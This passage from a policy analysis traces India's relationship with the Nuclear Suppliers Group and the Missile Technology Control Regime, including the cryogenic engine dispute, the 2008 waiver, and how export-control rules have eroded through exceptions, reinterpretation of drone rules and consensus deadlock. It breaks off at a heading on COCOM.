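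In practice, members do not decide independently. A small country with no nuclear exports will seldom fight a proposal that its larger allies support, so adding Malta hinders agreement much less than adding China. A small membership also does not guarantee agreement. In the 1970s the Nuclear Suppliers Group had fewer than twenty members and failed to agree on full-scope safeguards because France opposed them. In 2004, with 44 members, it adopted the catch-all clause. Growth seems not to have hindered technical changes much, since the group completed a review in 2013 that made 54 amendments to its lists.

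*The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports on a workshop in Brussels attended by officials from 30 of the group's members. Some participants thought that negotiating common criteria for an exception for Pakistan would take more effort than it was worth, given how little trade was at stake. One more member adds little to the difficulty of negotiations about a particular country unless it has a stake in that country, as China had in Pakistan. Even so, the suppliers had good reason to prefer having a large seller inside the group rather than outside it.

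Both groups have almost stopped growing. The nuclear group has admitted nobody since Serbia in 2013, and the missile regime has admitted only India since 2004.

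## India: from first target to partial insider

The members of the missile regime admitted India in 2016 on easier terms than they had given Argentina or Brazil. India gave up no missiles, kept its nuclear weapons and stayed outside the NPT. It has since joined two more supplier regimes. It can also buy reactors and uranium from members of the NSG, which was formed in response to India's own nuclear test, though India is still not a member.

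### Partial denial after 1974

India's description of its 1974 device as peaceful mattered legally as well as politically. According to Mark Hibbs (2024) in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Canada's 1954 agreement to supply the reactor may have allowed a peaceful explosion, but the American agreement to supply heavy water ruled one out. Four years before the test, the State Department had told its embassy in India that it saw no difference between developing a peaceful nuclear device and developing a weapon. The two countries had thus supplied the same reactor on different terms, the kind of gap that common guidelines could close.

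*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011) recounts that the United States halted its nuclear exports to India a few years after the test and worked to persuade other governments to do the same. The embargo was never complete. Until 1992 the group's guidelines let members sell India a reactor as long as inspectors monitored the items sold, and suppliers were strictest about enrichment and reprocessing. India also bought through intermediaries. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) describes a West German exporter who sent Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan by falsely declaring who would receive it.

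In 1992 the members changed the general rule to require full-scope safeguards, and legal sales to India largely stopped. India continued to call the group an unjust cartel and kept inspectors out of most of its facilities. In May 1998 it openly tested nuclear weapons, which brought new sanctions.

### The contract for a cryogenic engine

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) ran into the missile rules when it sought a cryogenic engine for the upper stage of a new rocket, the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). The rocket would carry communications satellites of about two tonnes towards an orbit 36,000 kilometres up. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which stay liquid only below about minus 253 and minus 183 degrees Celsius respectively. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do.

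ISRO approached the United States, Japan and France without success. In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, worth 2.35 billion rupees, or about $128 million at the time. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, Glavkosmos was to deliver two finished stages, with an option on three more, and the technology to make them in India.

The sale exceeded the missile regime's limits by a wide margin. Category I includes liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more, if they are usable in a rocket above the range and payload threshold. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, which comes to the same thing as the mass of propellant multiplied by its exhaust speed. The Soviet stage carried 12 tonnes of propellant, and the exhaust of a hydrogen engine travels at about 4,500 metres per second, so its total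 impulse was roughly

12,000 kg × 4,500 m/s = 54 million newton-seconds

or 49 times the limit. Yet nobody uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, because liquid hydrogen boils away and a crew would have to load it shortly before firing. American officials worried less about the engines than about the know-how that came with them. Learning to fit rocket stages together, for example, also helps an engineer who is designing a long-range missile.

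S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, had warned the agency about the Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal. He thought that it clearly violated the MTCR guidelines, that American law made sanctions inevitable, and that the Soviet Union was in no condition to resist the pressure. He later told a journalist, "No one in ISRO was willing to listen to me." The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes this remark from the journalist's book.

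On 11 May 1992 the United States barred ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning US government contracts. The State Department said in *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) that all the regime's members had found the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, and it offered to consider lifting the sanctions if the parties cancelled it. Neither India nor Russia was a member, although Russia had agreed to follow the guidelines, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* reported. S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asked the newspaper what entitled the Americans to have missiles and forbid them to everyone else.

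Russia, which had inherited the contract, held out for more than a year. It gave way when the United States coupled its threat with an offer of $400 million over four years for goods and services for the International Space Station, and access to the commercial market for nine satellite launches. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space team in the talks, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with Washington would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports these figures. The $350 million is well above the contract's original value, so Koptev may have been counting later orders, but Russia came out ahead either way. Koptev also said that cancelling would remove a potential competitor from the launch market. Indians who suspected a commercial motive behind the non-proliferation argument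 therefore had some evidence for it, at least on the Russian side.

On 16 July 1993 a Russian official handed India's ambassador in Moscow a paper invoking force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when events make performance impossible. Russia formally suspended the contract that October. Under the revised terms, ISRO paid the same price for four finished stages and two mock-ups but did not receive the technology. It later used its option to buy three more stages.

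The United States was more lenient over Russia's transfers to Brazil two years later, but Brazil was about to join the missile regime, which India had no plan to do. The dispute changed Russia's position more than India's. Russia adopted export controls modelled on the regime's guidelines in January 1993 and became a member in 1995, while ISRO began working to reproduce the engine.

### How much of the delay came from denial

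ISRO started its own cryogenic project in April 1994. It began testing an engine on the ground in February 2000 and flew one in April 2010, but the flight failed. An Indian cryogenic engine first worked in flight on 5 January 2014, as the government told parliament a month later (Lok Sabha, *Cryogenic Technology*, 2014).

The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* argues that India should have reached this point two decades earlier, and that the denial of technology was a major reason it did not. Two decades is too high an estimate, since even the Soviet contract would not have produced an Indian engine by 1994. Before deciding to import, ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop the engine on its own and six with foreign technology. The table applies those estimates to different starting dates.

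| Path | Start | ISRO's estimate | Expected flight | Years before January 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own development, straight after ISRO's design study | End of 1983 | 15 years | End of 1998 | 15 |
| Soviet technology, contract honoured | January 1991 | 6 years | Early 1997 | 17 |
| Own development instead of the contract | January 1991 | 15 years | Early 2006 | 8 |
| Own development after the cancellation | April 1994 | 15 years | Spring 2009 | 5 |

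On these figures, the cancellation delayed India by seventeen years, but ISRO's forecasts were poor. In July 1993 its chairman, U. R. Rao, told The Hindu that a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine would be ready in about four years. ISRO's engineers were privately saying ten, and it took twenty to succeed. If ISRO was equally wrong about the Soviet technology, and needed twelve years instead of six, the engine would have flown in about 2003, and the cancellation delayed it by about eleven years.

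ISRO's own choices had left it dependent on the Soviet contract. It closed its first cryogenic project in 1974. Around the same time, a French company offered it hydrogen-engine technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined so that it could concentrate on a different French engine. When ISRO asked for the technology in the 1980s, the price was a thousand times higher. By then ISRO had a 15-volume study recommending an Indian engine, but it spent most of the decade deciding whether to build or buy. By its own estimate, if it had started work in 1983, it would have had an engine only a year or two later than under the contract.

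Some of the delay after 1994 had other causes. That year, police arrested S. Nambi Narayanan, the head of ISRO's cryogenics division, in an espionage case that proved false, and The Space Review reports that the programme suffered significantly. But ISRO may have had Russian drawings to work from. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists claimed to have obtained drawings of the engine from Russian experts despite the American objections.

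India was also still able to fly the rocket without the technology. The GSLV first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage, about five years after its original target. The Russian stages were heavier and less efficient than promised, so the first flight carried 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. Only two of the six launches that used them succeeded, and the Russian stage caused two of the four failures. The denial of the technology probably delayed India's mastery of the engine by about a decade, and its satellite launches by rather less.

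### The bargain of 2005

By the time the GSLV flew, Washington was reconsidering its nuclear embargo. Hibbs reports that George W. Bush's future cabinet members were preparing civilian nuclear cooperation with India before he took office in January 2001. The new administration saw a growing, democratic India as a counterweight to China. India was also seeking closer ties with the United States and beginning to identify with the countries that had nuclear technology.

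On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan for full civil nuclear trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to "adjust international regimes". American law required a formal cooperation agreement before any reactor sale, and India would have to negotiate inspections with the IAEA. The NSG would also have to set aside its full-scope rule, because India would not open its weapons programme to inspectors.

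The members later listed India's promises in the text of their decision, published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*. India undertook to:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in phases, and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol covering the civilian facilities;
- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
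- maintain an effective national system of export controls;
- match its control lists to those of the NSG and follow the group's guidelines;
- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, and work with others towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

Several of these promises required little change from India. It had already announced the moratorium after its 1998 tests, the Security Council had required export controls of every state since 2004, and governments had not begun negotiating the treaty on weapons material. Separating the facilities was a larger concession, but India decided which ones to call civilian. The inspection agreement, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008, covers only listed facilities and material.

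### How reluctant members came to agree

The United States at first considered asking the group to exempt India based on criteria that another state might one day have met too. It then joined France and Russia in insisting on an exception for India alone. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, all three hoped to sell India nuclear equipment.

The members met in Vienna from 4 September 2008. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement to reassure them, and in it he repeated India's call for the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons" (Mukherjee's *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India*, 2008). Several governments had reservations, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out. The United States put direct diplomatic pressure on the doubters, and on 6 September all 45 members agreed.

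Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the waiver for India by refusing to agree. Some accepted it reluctantly and resented the way the United States had obtained their agreement. When the United States proposed Indian membership in 2011, a number of governments urged it not to use the same methods again.

### What the waiver permits

Members may now sell India trigger-list goods, such as reactors and fuel, without requiring full-scope safeguards. The goods must be for peaceful purposes and go to a civilian facility under IAEA safeguards, and the sale must meet all the other conditions in the guidelines. Members may also sell dual-use goods to those facilities. For these dual-use sales, a licensing officer can disregard that India is outside the NPT and runs other plants that are not under IAEA safeguards.

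The waiver does not oblige anyone to sell, and it does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. It also leaves in force the group's special restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011 the members tightened those restrictions so that only NPT parties qualify. The change excluded India without naming it, and India had no vote on it.

Another Indian nuclear test would not end the waiver automatically. Any member that thinks circumstances have changed can call for consultations, and the members can then agree to stop supplies. They decide by consensus, so a single member could block a collective cut-off, but each government could still stop its own sales.

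India also received a limited role in making the rules. The members asked their chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines and report back, so India can comment on proposed amendments but cannot block them.

A common objection to the waiver is that India has little uranium of its own, so each tonne it imports for power reactors frees a tonne of domestic uranium for weapons. Inspectors can track the imported uranium but not the domestic uranium it replaces, so they could not tell whether that uranium went into weapons.

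### Entry to three regimes without China

On 8 November 2010 the White House announced that it would support India's full membership of the NSG and the other multilateral export control regimes. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers exports of conventional weapons and related dual-use goods. None of the three requires members to belong to the NPT. China belongs to none of them, so it could not veto India's entry.

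By 2016 India had long-range ballistic missiles and its own cryogenic engine, so the missile regime's members could no longer deny it much, but they could still get a promise from India about what it would sell to others.

India's conduct since then has raised doubts among officials who deal with the nuclear group. One told Hibbs anonymously that "India has been difficult" inside the three regimes, but gave no details because the regimes' discussions are confidential, so the remark is weak evidence. Hibbs also mentions that soon after joining the missile regime, India arranged with Russia to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile, and that Western governments which had backed India's membership criticised the project. Joining had evidently not made India share their view of what restraint required.

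### The blocked bid for the nuclear group

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan sent its own application on 20 May. China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India. The members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June and agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

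India wanted the members to judge it on its own record. It had put its civilian reactors under inspection and adopted the group's lists, and unlike Pakistan, it had no Khan network to explain. Pakistan and China replied that the group should agree on one set of criteria for all applicants outside the NPT. China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, called NPT membership one of the "prerequisite factors" for joining, the Arms Control Association reports.

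The group's written rules are looser, which favours India. Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy for States Not Party to the NPT*, points out that they make membership of the treaty a factor to weigh, not a strict requirement. But the group's practice favours China, because every government admitted since France joined the treaty in 1992 had either joined it too or accepted full-scope safeguards.

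Hibbs had argued for a general policy four months before the Seoul meeting. If members decided on one country at a time, he argued, they could support or oppose it on grounds unrelated to export controls, and powerful states could press the others through their bilateral relations. NPT parties that had objected to the 2008 waiver would also see a second exception as further proof that the group followed expediency. The events of 2016 supported at least the first part of this argument. The United States wanted India admitted before President Obama left office, and Indian diplomats and some members attributed China's opposition to its rivalry with India. One official thought China feared that membership would help India win a permanent seat on the Security Council.

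Criteria that apply to every applicant could still treat India and Pakistan differently. For example, the group could require that an applicant's scientists and companies had supplied no enrichment technology to a secret weapons programme since 1980, a test Pakistan would fail. The members would therefore still have to argue about which criteria to choose, knowing whom each one would exclude.

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and later became head of the IAEA, tried to devise criteria that could apply to all future candidates. He also got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan once India had joined. One government objected to his approach on procedural grounds, and others thought his criteria favoured India. China's public position was hardening by then, and it came to insist that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean disarming.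 The same condition would keep Pakistan out, so many members concluded that China was not seriously trying to get its ally admitted.

Accounts differ on whether China alone opposed India's admission. The Arms Control Association reports that every other member supported it. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary, says Switzerland and Austria also resisted. Both may be partly right, because American pressure seems to have overcome the objections of nearly all the other doubters by the end of 2016. Governments that expected China to refuse also risked little by agreeing. By 2024, according to Hibbs, a number of significant suppliers did not want to admit India or Pakistan yet, although some of them officially supported India in principle.

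### What membership would add

Hibbs argued in November 2024 that membership would do little for India's nuclear industry. The waiver already lets India buy reactors, fuel and engineering services for its inspected plants, and it has signed cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states. A decade earlier, India had planned twelve power plants with American and French companies, but none had been built. Officials from the countries involved blamed India's nuclear accident liability rules, which differed from international standards, more than its absence from the NPT. Membership would also do little to protect the waiver, since revoking it already requires consensus.

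This is convincing about imports, but India has had a reason to want a vote since the enrichment rules were tightened in 2011. As a member, it could have shaped the text, as Argentina and Brazil did. India also hopes to become a supplier of nuclear equipment, which would make a say in the rules more valuable. Hibbs also gives weight to prestige and domestic politics. The Congress party obtained the 2008 waiver, and membership would let Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party outdo Congress.

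### Australia's uranium decision

The waiver's value to India has depended on what individual suppliers chose to sell. Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium resources, had long refused to sell to India unless it signed the NPT. In 2014 the two governments signed a supply agreement, which came into force in November 2015, but exports stalled. On 9 July 2026, almost eighteen years after the waiver, Modi and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the administrative arrangement needed to start exports. ABC News' *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate* (2026) notes that the two leaders did not immediately say how much uranium Australia would sell, or when.

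Reports explain the long wait differently. ABC News attributes it to concern that India could use the uranium in weapons. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) says a parliamentary committee wanted India to meet conditions on its nuclear regulator, routine inspections and plans for dismantling old reactors before sales began. The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026) credits India's SHANTI Act, which overhauled its civil nuclear law and opened the industry to foreign investment. These accounts are compatible, and all concern conditions that Australia set on its own. Canada had moved faster. The Canadian company Cameco first supplied India under a five-year contract that began in 2015, and in March 2026 it agreed to deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, for an estimated $1.9 billion.

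India continues to ask Nuclear Suppliers Group members for support. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports that when Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the two governments' joint statement reaffirmed Slovakia's "constructive approach" to India's membership. That phrase doesn't commit Slovakia to much. Hibbs found in 2024 that neither India nor China was pressing the group for a decision, and India is still not a member.

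### Did India accept the rules, or did the members accept India?

The 2008 waiver was an accommodation, meaning the members gave an excluded state some of the benefits of trade without changing the general rule. India's place in the missile regime is more than that, since it has the same vote and duties as Japan or France.

India has accepted the nuclear group's rules for its own exports. It copied the group's lists, promised not to spread enrichment technology, and in 2016 formally undertook to follow the guidelines, including the full-scope condition that it rejects for itself. India had few nuclear exports to give up, but this was still a real reversal by a government that had spent thirty years calling the group illegitimate. It has never accepted the central rule as a buyer. It kept its weapons, still closes its military facilities to inspectors, and still considers the NPT discriminatory.

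The members thus moved further than India did on the question that had divided them since the 1970s. India's clean export record made it easier for them to agree, but that record was not new in 2005. The United States now wanted a partner against China, and several exporters wanted Indian contracts. Pakistan had tested its weapons in the same month as India and had the same status under the treaty. It asked for equal treatment but received no waiver, without similar backing or a similar market.

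## How the rules erode

India's 2008 exemption required the agreement of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but most of the weakening of the two regimes has needed no such decision. A rule erodes when members apply it to fewer goods, to fewer buyers or on easier conditions, whereas a regime collapses when its members dissolve the group or stop applying its rules altogether. Outsiders can also bypass a regime by selling what its members refuse to sell, even if every member follows the rules. Because erosion can happen without any change to the guidelines, the evidence for it lies mostly in what governments license.

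### Fuel for Tarapur, reactors for Pakistan

The full-scope safeguards rule of 1992 came with two exceptions. In exceptional cases, a member may supply a country that refuses full inspections if the goods are essential to the safe operation of an existing safeguarded plant. The rule also exempts agreements made before April 1992 or, for governments that accepted the guidelines later, before the date they accepted them. Both exceptions are sensible. Refusing to replace a reactor's worn-out valve makes nobody safer, and few governments would join a group that required them to break contracts.

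Russia used the safety exception to ship fuel to India's Tarapur plant in January 2001. According to Hibbs, it argued that withholding the fuel would raise safety risks. General Electric supplied the plant's two reactors, which have produced power since 1969. They burn low-enriched uranium, which India had to import. The United States stopped supplying it after Congress tightened American law in 1978. France took over, followed by China, which was still outside the group.

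Tarapur was an existing plant under inspection, so the shipment met those two conditions. But running short of fuel does not make a reactor dangerous. It produces less power, and its operators can shut it down and keep it cool. The best case for Russia's argument is that operators under pressure to produce electricity may leave old fuel in the core too long. That could happen at any reactor, so an exception that covered it would cover almost all fuel. Nearly every other member objected, but the group could not overrule Russia. Russia sent more fuel in 2006 and no longer needed the argument after the 2008 waiver.

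China has taken the exception for old agreements much further. In 1991 it agreed to build a reactor of about 300 megawatts at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and it signed for a second in 2004, shortly before it joined the group. It then built two more at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017. It also built two near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each, which started up in 2021 and 2022. At the end of 2024 it began building another of the larger type at Chashma. The reactors that followed the first two make up roughly four fifths of the capacity China has completed in Pakistan.

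According to Hibbs, China claims that it concluded the supply agreements for all these plants before 1992. That is hard to believe for Karachi, even with the more generous cut-off of May 2004, when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because Chinese companies did not finish designing that type of reactor until the 2010s. China is presumably counting a general nuclear cooperation agreement that it signed with Pakistan in 1986. If such an agreement counts as a supply agreement, the exception has no end date, and China can keep adding reactors for as long as Pakistan wants them.

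The IAEA inspects the Chinese-built reactors, so they are not an obvious source of weapons material. But Pakistan has obtained them without opening the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection, which the members adopted the 1992 rule to prevent. American officials said that the later reactors would need the group's consent, but China never asked for it. To get its waiver, India at least had to make promises that every member accepted, whereas a government that stretches an exception decides alone whether its case qualifies. The members were also poorly placed to insist on the rule for Pakistan because they had already set it aside for India.

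### How a drone became a fighter aircraft

The missile regime's threshold of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range applies to drones as well as rockets. Large American surveillance and strike drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper exceed it, so their export is subject to the Category I presumption of denial. The regime has never covered aircraft with a pilot on board, although an F-16 can carry a nuclear bomb.

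In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the rule for some drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the proposal of March 2018, which would have moved drones below a certain speed into the more lenient Category II. The United States settled on a limit of 800 kilometres per hour. At that speed a drone takes over 22 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, and a Reaper, which flies at less than 500, takes at least 36. A ballistic missile takes about four. Air defences have much more time to stop a slow aircraft, so a government with a nuclear warhead would probably choose something else to carry it. This argument is weaker for chemical and biological agents, which a slow drone could spray.

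American diplomats pressed the proposal at two full meetings of the regime and five meetings of its technical experts. They revised it in response to comments but could not get consensus. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the speed limit on its own. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* (2020) called this an exercise of "national discretion" and invited the other members to do the same.

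In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, made the legal argument that the guidelines set a presumption against Category I exports but do not prohibit them. A presumption that nothing could overcome would be a prohibition. Courts presume defendants innocent but still convict some of them. Similarly, a government may approve a Category I sale if it has good enough reasons.

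Ford is right about the text, but the comparison with a court weakens the case for the policy. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the United States overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft, whoever the buyer. American officials would still examine each sale, but under the looser standard. The guidelines also expect Category I exports only on "rare occasions", which is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to win a larger share of the market.

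Ford blamed the deadlock on stalling by some members, and hinted at Russia by saying that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up any reform. But Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close US allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the change. Critics quoted in Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020) feared that other exporters would now sidestep the guidelines too.

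The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added to it in January 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) announced more flexibility in exporting Category I missiles and space launchers, as well as drones, to selected partners with strong export controls. The Arms Control Association notes that this loosened a policy dating from 1993. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that on 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration announced it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This change removed drones from the presumption of denial.

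| Date | American change | What it covered | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Treated slower drones as Category II | Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h | Presumption of denial for cruise missiles and faster drones |
| January 2025 | Case-by-case flexibility for selected partners | Category I missiles, drones and space launchers | No exports of complete factories |
| September 2025 | Reviewed drones like fighter aircraft | Drones | Missile rules for missiles |
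| January 2026 | Ended individual licences for some sales to close partners | Some longer-range civil drones below the Category I threshold | The 500 kg and 300 km threshold |
| August 2026 | Ended national security controls on many civil drones | Civil drones that fly for less than three hours | Missile controls on drones with a range of 300 km or more |

The two rule changes in 2026 did not weaken the presumption of denial any further. In *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, let certain cargo and crop-spraying drones go to close partners without an individual licence. It excluded any drone that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and expected to receive only 30 fewer licence applications a year. The August rule eased controls on many short-endurance drones, but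 as Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains, the missile controls on longer-range and heavier drones remain.

A rule can erode more slowly in practice than on paper. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), from the news site Al-Monitor, reports that the September 2025 decision unlocked the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia had requested, even though the Reaper is slow enough to have benefited from the 2020 policy. CSIS explains that in 2020 the administration left the detailed guidance to the State Department's non-proliferation offices, whose process added delays and conditions. Officials who had spent years refusing such sales evidently went on applying some of the old caution.

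Defenders of the changes can also say that the United States had been stricter than it had promised to be. CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* argues that Washington had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial and refused even close allies without weapons programmes. The refusals were never total, since the Congressional Research Service records exports of Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Still, some of the loosening probably brought American practice closer to the agreed text, though this defence is stronger for an occasional sale to an ally than for a hundred drones to Saudi Arabia.

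More worryingly, one reinterpretation may make the next easier. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Seven years later the United States had partly relaxed it for missile exports to its partners, and CSIS now wants a presumption of approval for close allies. The change had other causes besides the drone precedent. The Biden administration wanted to build weapons jointly with Australia and Britain, and missiles had become standard in conventional war. But both administrations presented their changes as consistent with the guidelines, and by January 2025 that argument was familiar.

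### North Korea's Scuds

American officials justified the drone policy by arguing that refusing to sell had not stopped drones from spreading and had left the market to suppliers outside the regime, such as China, that scrutinized buyers less. Sales by outside suppliers can therefore erode a regime's rules, but they do not always do so.

North Korea has been the most persistent missile seller outside the regime. It obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them, and by the late 1980s was selling them to Iran for its war with Iraq. It later supplied longer-range missiles, or the technology for them, to Iran and Pakistan, and sold Scuds to several Arab governments. Ford describes it as selling to any country willing to pay.

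The missile regime had little power over a sale when the seller had never accepted its guidelines and the buyer was free to buy, as with North Korea and Yemen in 2002. That December the Spanish navy, at American request, stopped the cargo ship *So San* in the Arabian Sea and found fifteen North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them legally, and the United States let the ship go because it could find no law that allowed it to seize the missiles. The following year the United States and ten other governments started the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal agreement to help one another stop suspicious shipments where the law permits.

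In 2006 the UN Security Council banned North Korea from exporting missiles, and Russia voted for the ban. Yet North Korea and Iran have since supplied missiles or drones to Russia, which belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia did not break the regime's guidelines by buying them, because the guidelines restrict only exports. CSIS says "the game may be up" when former targets become suppliers. Export controls can still deny a buyer better parts than North Korea makes, so this goes too far as a judgement on export controls in general. It is a stronger argument against expecting Russia to help the other members tighten their rules against these two suppliers.

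### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, the best-known seller outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, depended heavily on companies in its member countries. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in a European uranium enrichment project. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975 and led the country's enrichment programme, which bought many components from European firms. From the late 1980s his network sold the same technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

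Libya placed the most ambitious order, for a complete enrichment plant. The network divided the work so that few of the companies needed to know the whole plan. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, a trading company in Dubai handled shipments, and engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa contributed other pieces. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa were members. In October 2003 American and Italian officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Taranto, where they removed containers of Malaysian-made parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

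The members responded that year by tightening their rules with the catch-all clause for unlisted goods, and the Security Council passed Resolution 1540. Hibbs adds that Pakistan embraced nuclear trade controls after years of defying the group's guidelines.

Sales by outsiders thus led to stricter rules for centrifuges and looser ones for drones. The most likely reason for the difference is commercial. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, wanted to sell to the governments that were turning to Chinese drones, and lobbied Washington for permission. No large Western company was lobbying to sell enrichment plants to Libya. Governments also agreed that nobody should have the centrifuges Khan was selling, whereas many of them wanted armed drones for themselves and their allies. An outside seller is most likely to erode a regime when it takes customers that members want to supply.

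### Deadlock since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms. These regimes make decisions unanimously, so after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other members still needed the agreement of a government that many of them were sanctioning.

SIPRI found that the regimes still held in-person plenaries in 2022 and made a few changes to their lists. In 2023, according to SIPRI, the three groups that include Russia had difficulty agreeing on post-plenary statements, chairs and new categories of controlled goods, but still updated existing entries. The updates continued in 2024. In 2025 Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list, SIPRI reports, though members published a revised list that December. The nuclear group amended its entry for turboexpanders the same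 year, and in a statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) all 48 members, including Russia and China, reaffirmed their guidelines and lists.

Members have generally been able to agree on technical corrections but not on new categories of controlled technology. A corrected temperature range helps exporters everywhere know whether they need a licence, and it does Russia no harm. A new category restricts who may buy a technology that has so far been traded freely. Since 2022 Russia has been one of the buyers many members most want to refuse, so it has little reason to help them write such a rule.

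The invasion made agreement harder in groups that were already finding it hard. The University of Liège (2024) lists Russian obstruction as only one reason new controls have stalled, along with the technical difficulty of defining cyber-surveillance products. The missile regime had problems before the war. Alberque and Wright describe last-minute lobbying to persuade governments to take the chair, and the American drone proposal had failed by 2020.

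### What consensus protects

Diplomats often defend the consensus requirement by saying that it preserves the regimes. A simple model helps to test that claim. Suppose each government prefers a certain strictness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and accepts a small change to a rule only if it moves the rule towards that preference. If the members' preferences run from 3 to 8 and the present rule stands at 5, the government at 3 will veto anything stricter and the government at 8 anything looser. The same vetoes block change anywhere between 3 and 8, so all the members could agree to change the rule only if it were below 3 or above 8. If a quarrel moves one member's preference from 3 to 1, the range in which the rule cannot change widens to between 1 and 8.

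The consensus requirement therefore makes old rules as hard to remove as new ones are to adopt. The missile regime's threshold has survived three years of pressure from its most powerful member, and other governments can still invoke it. But the requirement also protects exceptions such as India's waiver, and it lets any member block a decision over an unrelated dispute. According to Alberque and Wright, Italy held up India's entry to the missile regime because India had arrested two Italian servicemen.

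The model also shows the limit of that protection, because each government applies the rule for itself, and practice can diverge in both directions while the wording stays the same. The government at 3 can interpret the rule as if it were set at 3, and the one at 8 can add stricter national controls. The United States has lately done both. When it could not get a looser rule for drones, it reinterpreted the old one, and when Russia blocked stricter rules at Wassenaar, it adopted its own national controls.

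Governments are more likely to loosen their application of the rules than to tighten it, because a strict government loses sales to a lax one. They would loosen it further without an agreed text. Ford had to write a long defence of the American drone policy against guidelines that the United States could not change, and the United States still bans exports of complete missile factories. Majority voting would let members adopt new controls over Russian objections, but Russia, one of the world's largest exporters of reactors, might then leave. For the nuclear group, a Russia that obstructs new controls but still applies the guidelines to most of its exports is probably better than one that competes without them.

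### COCOM, a regime that did end

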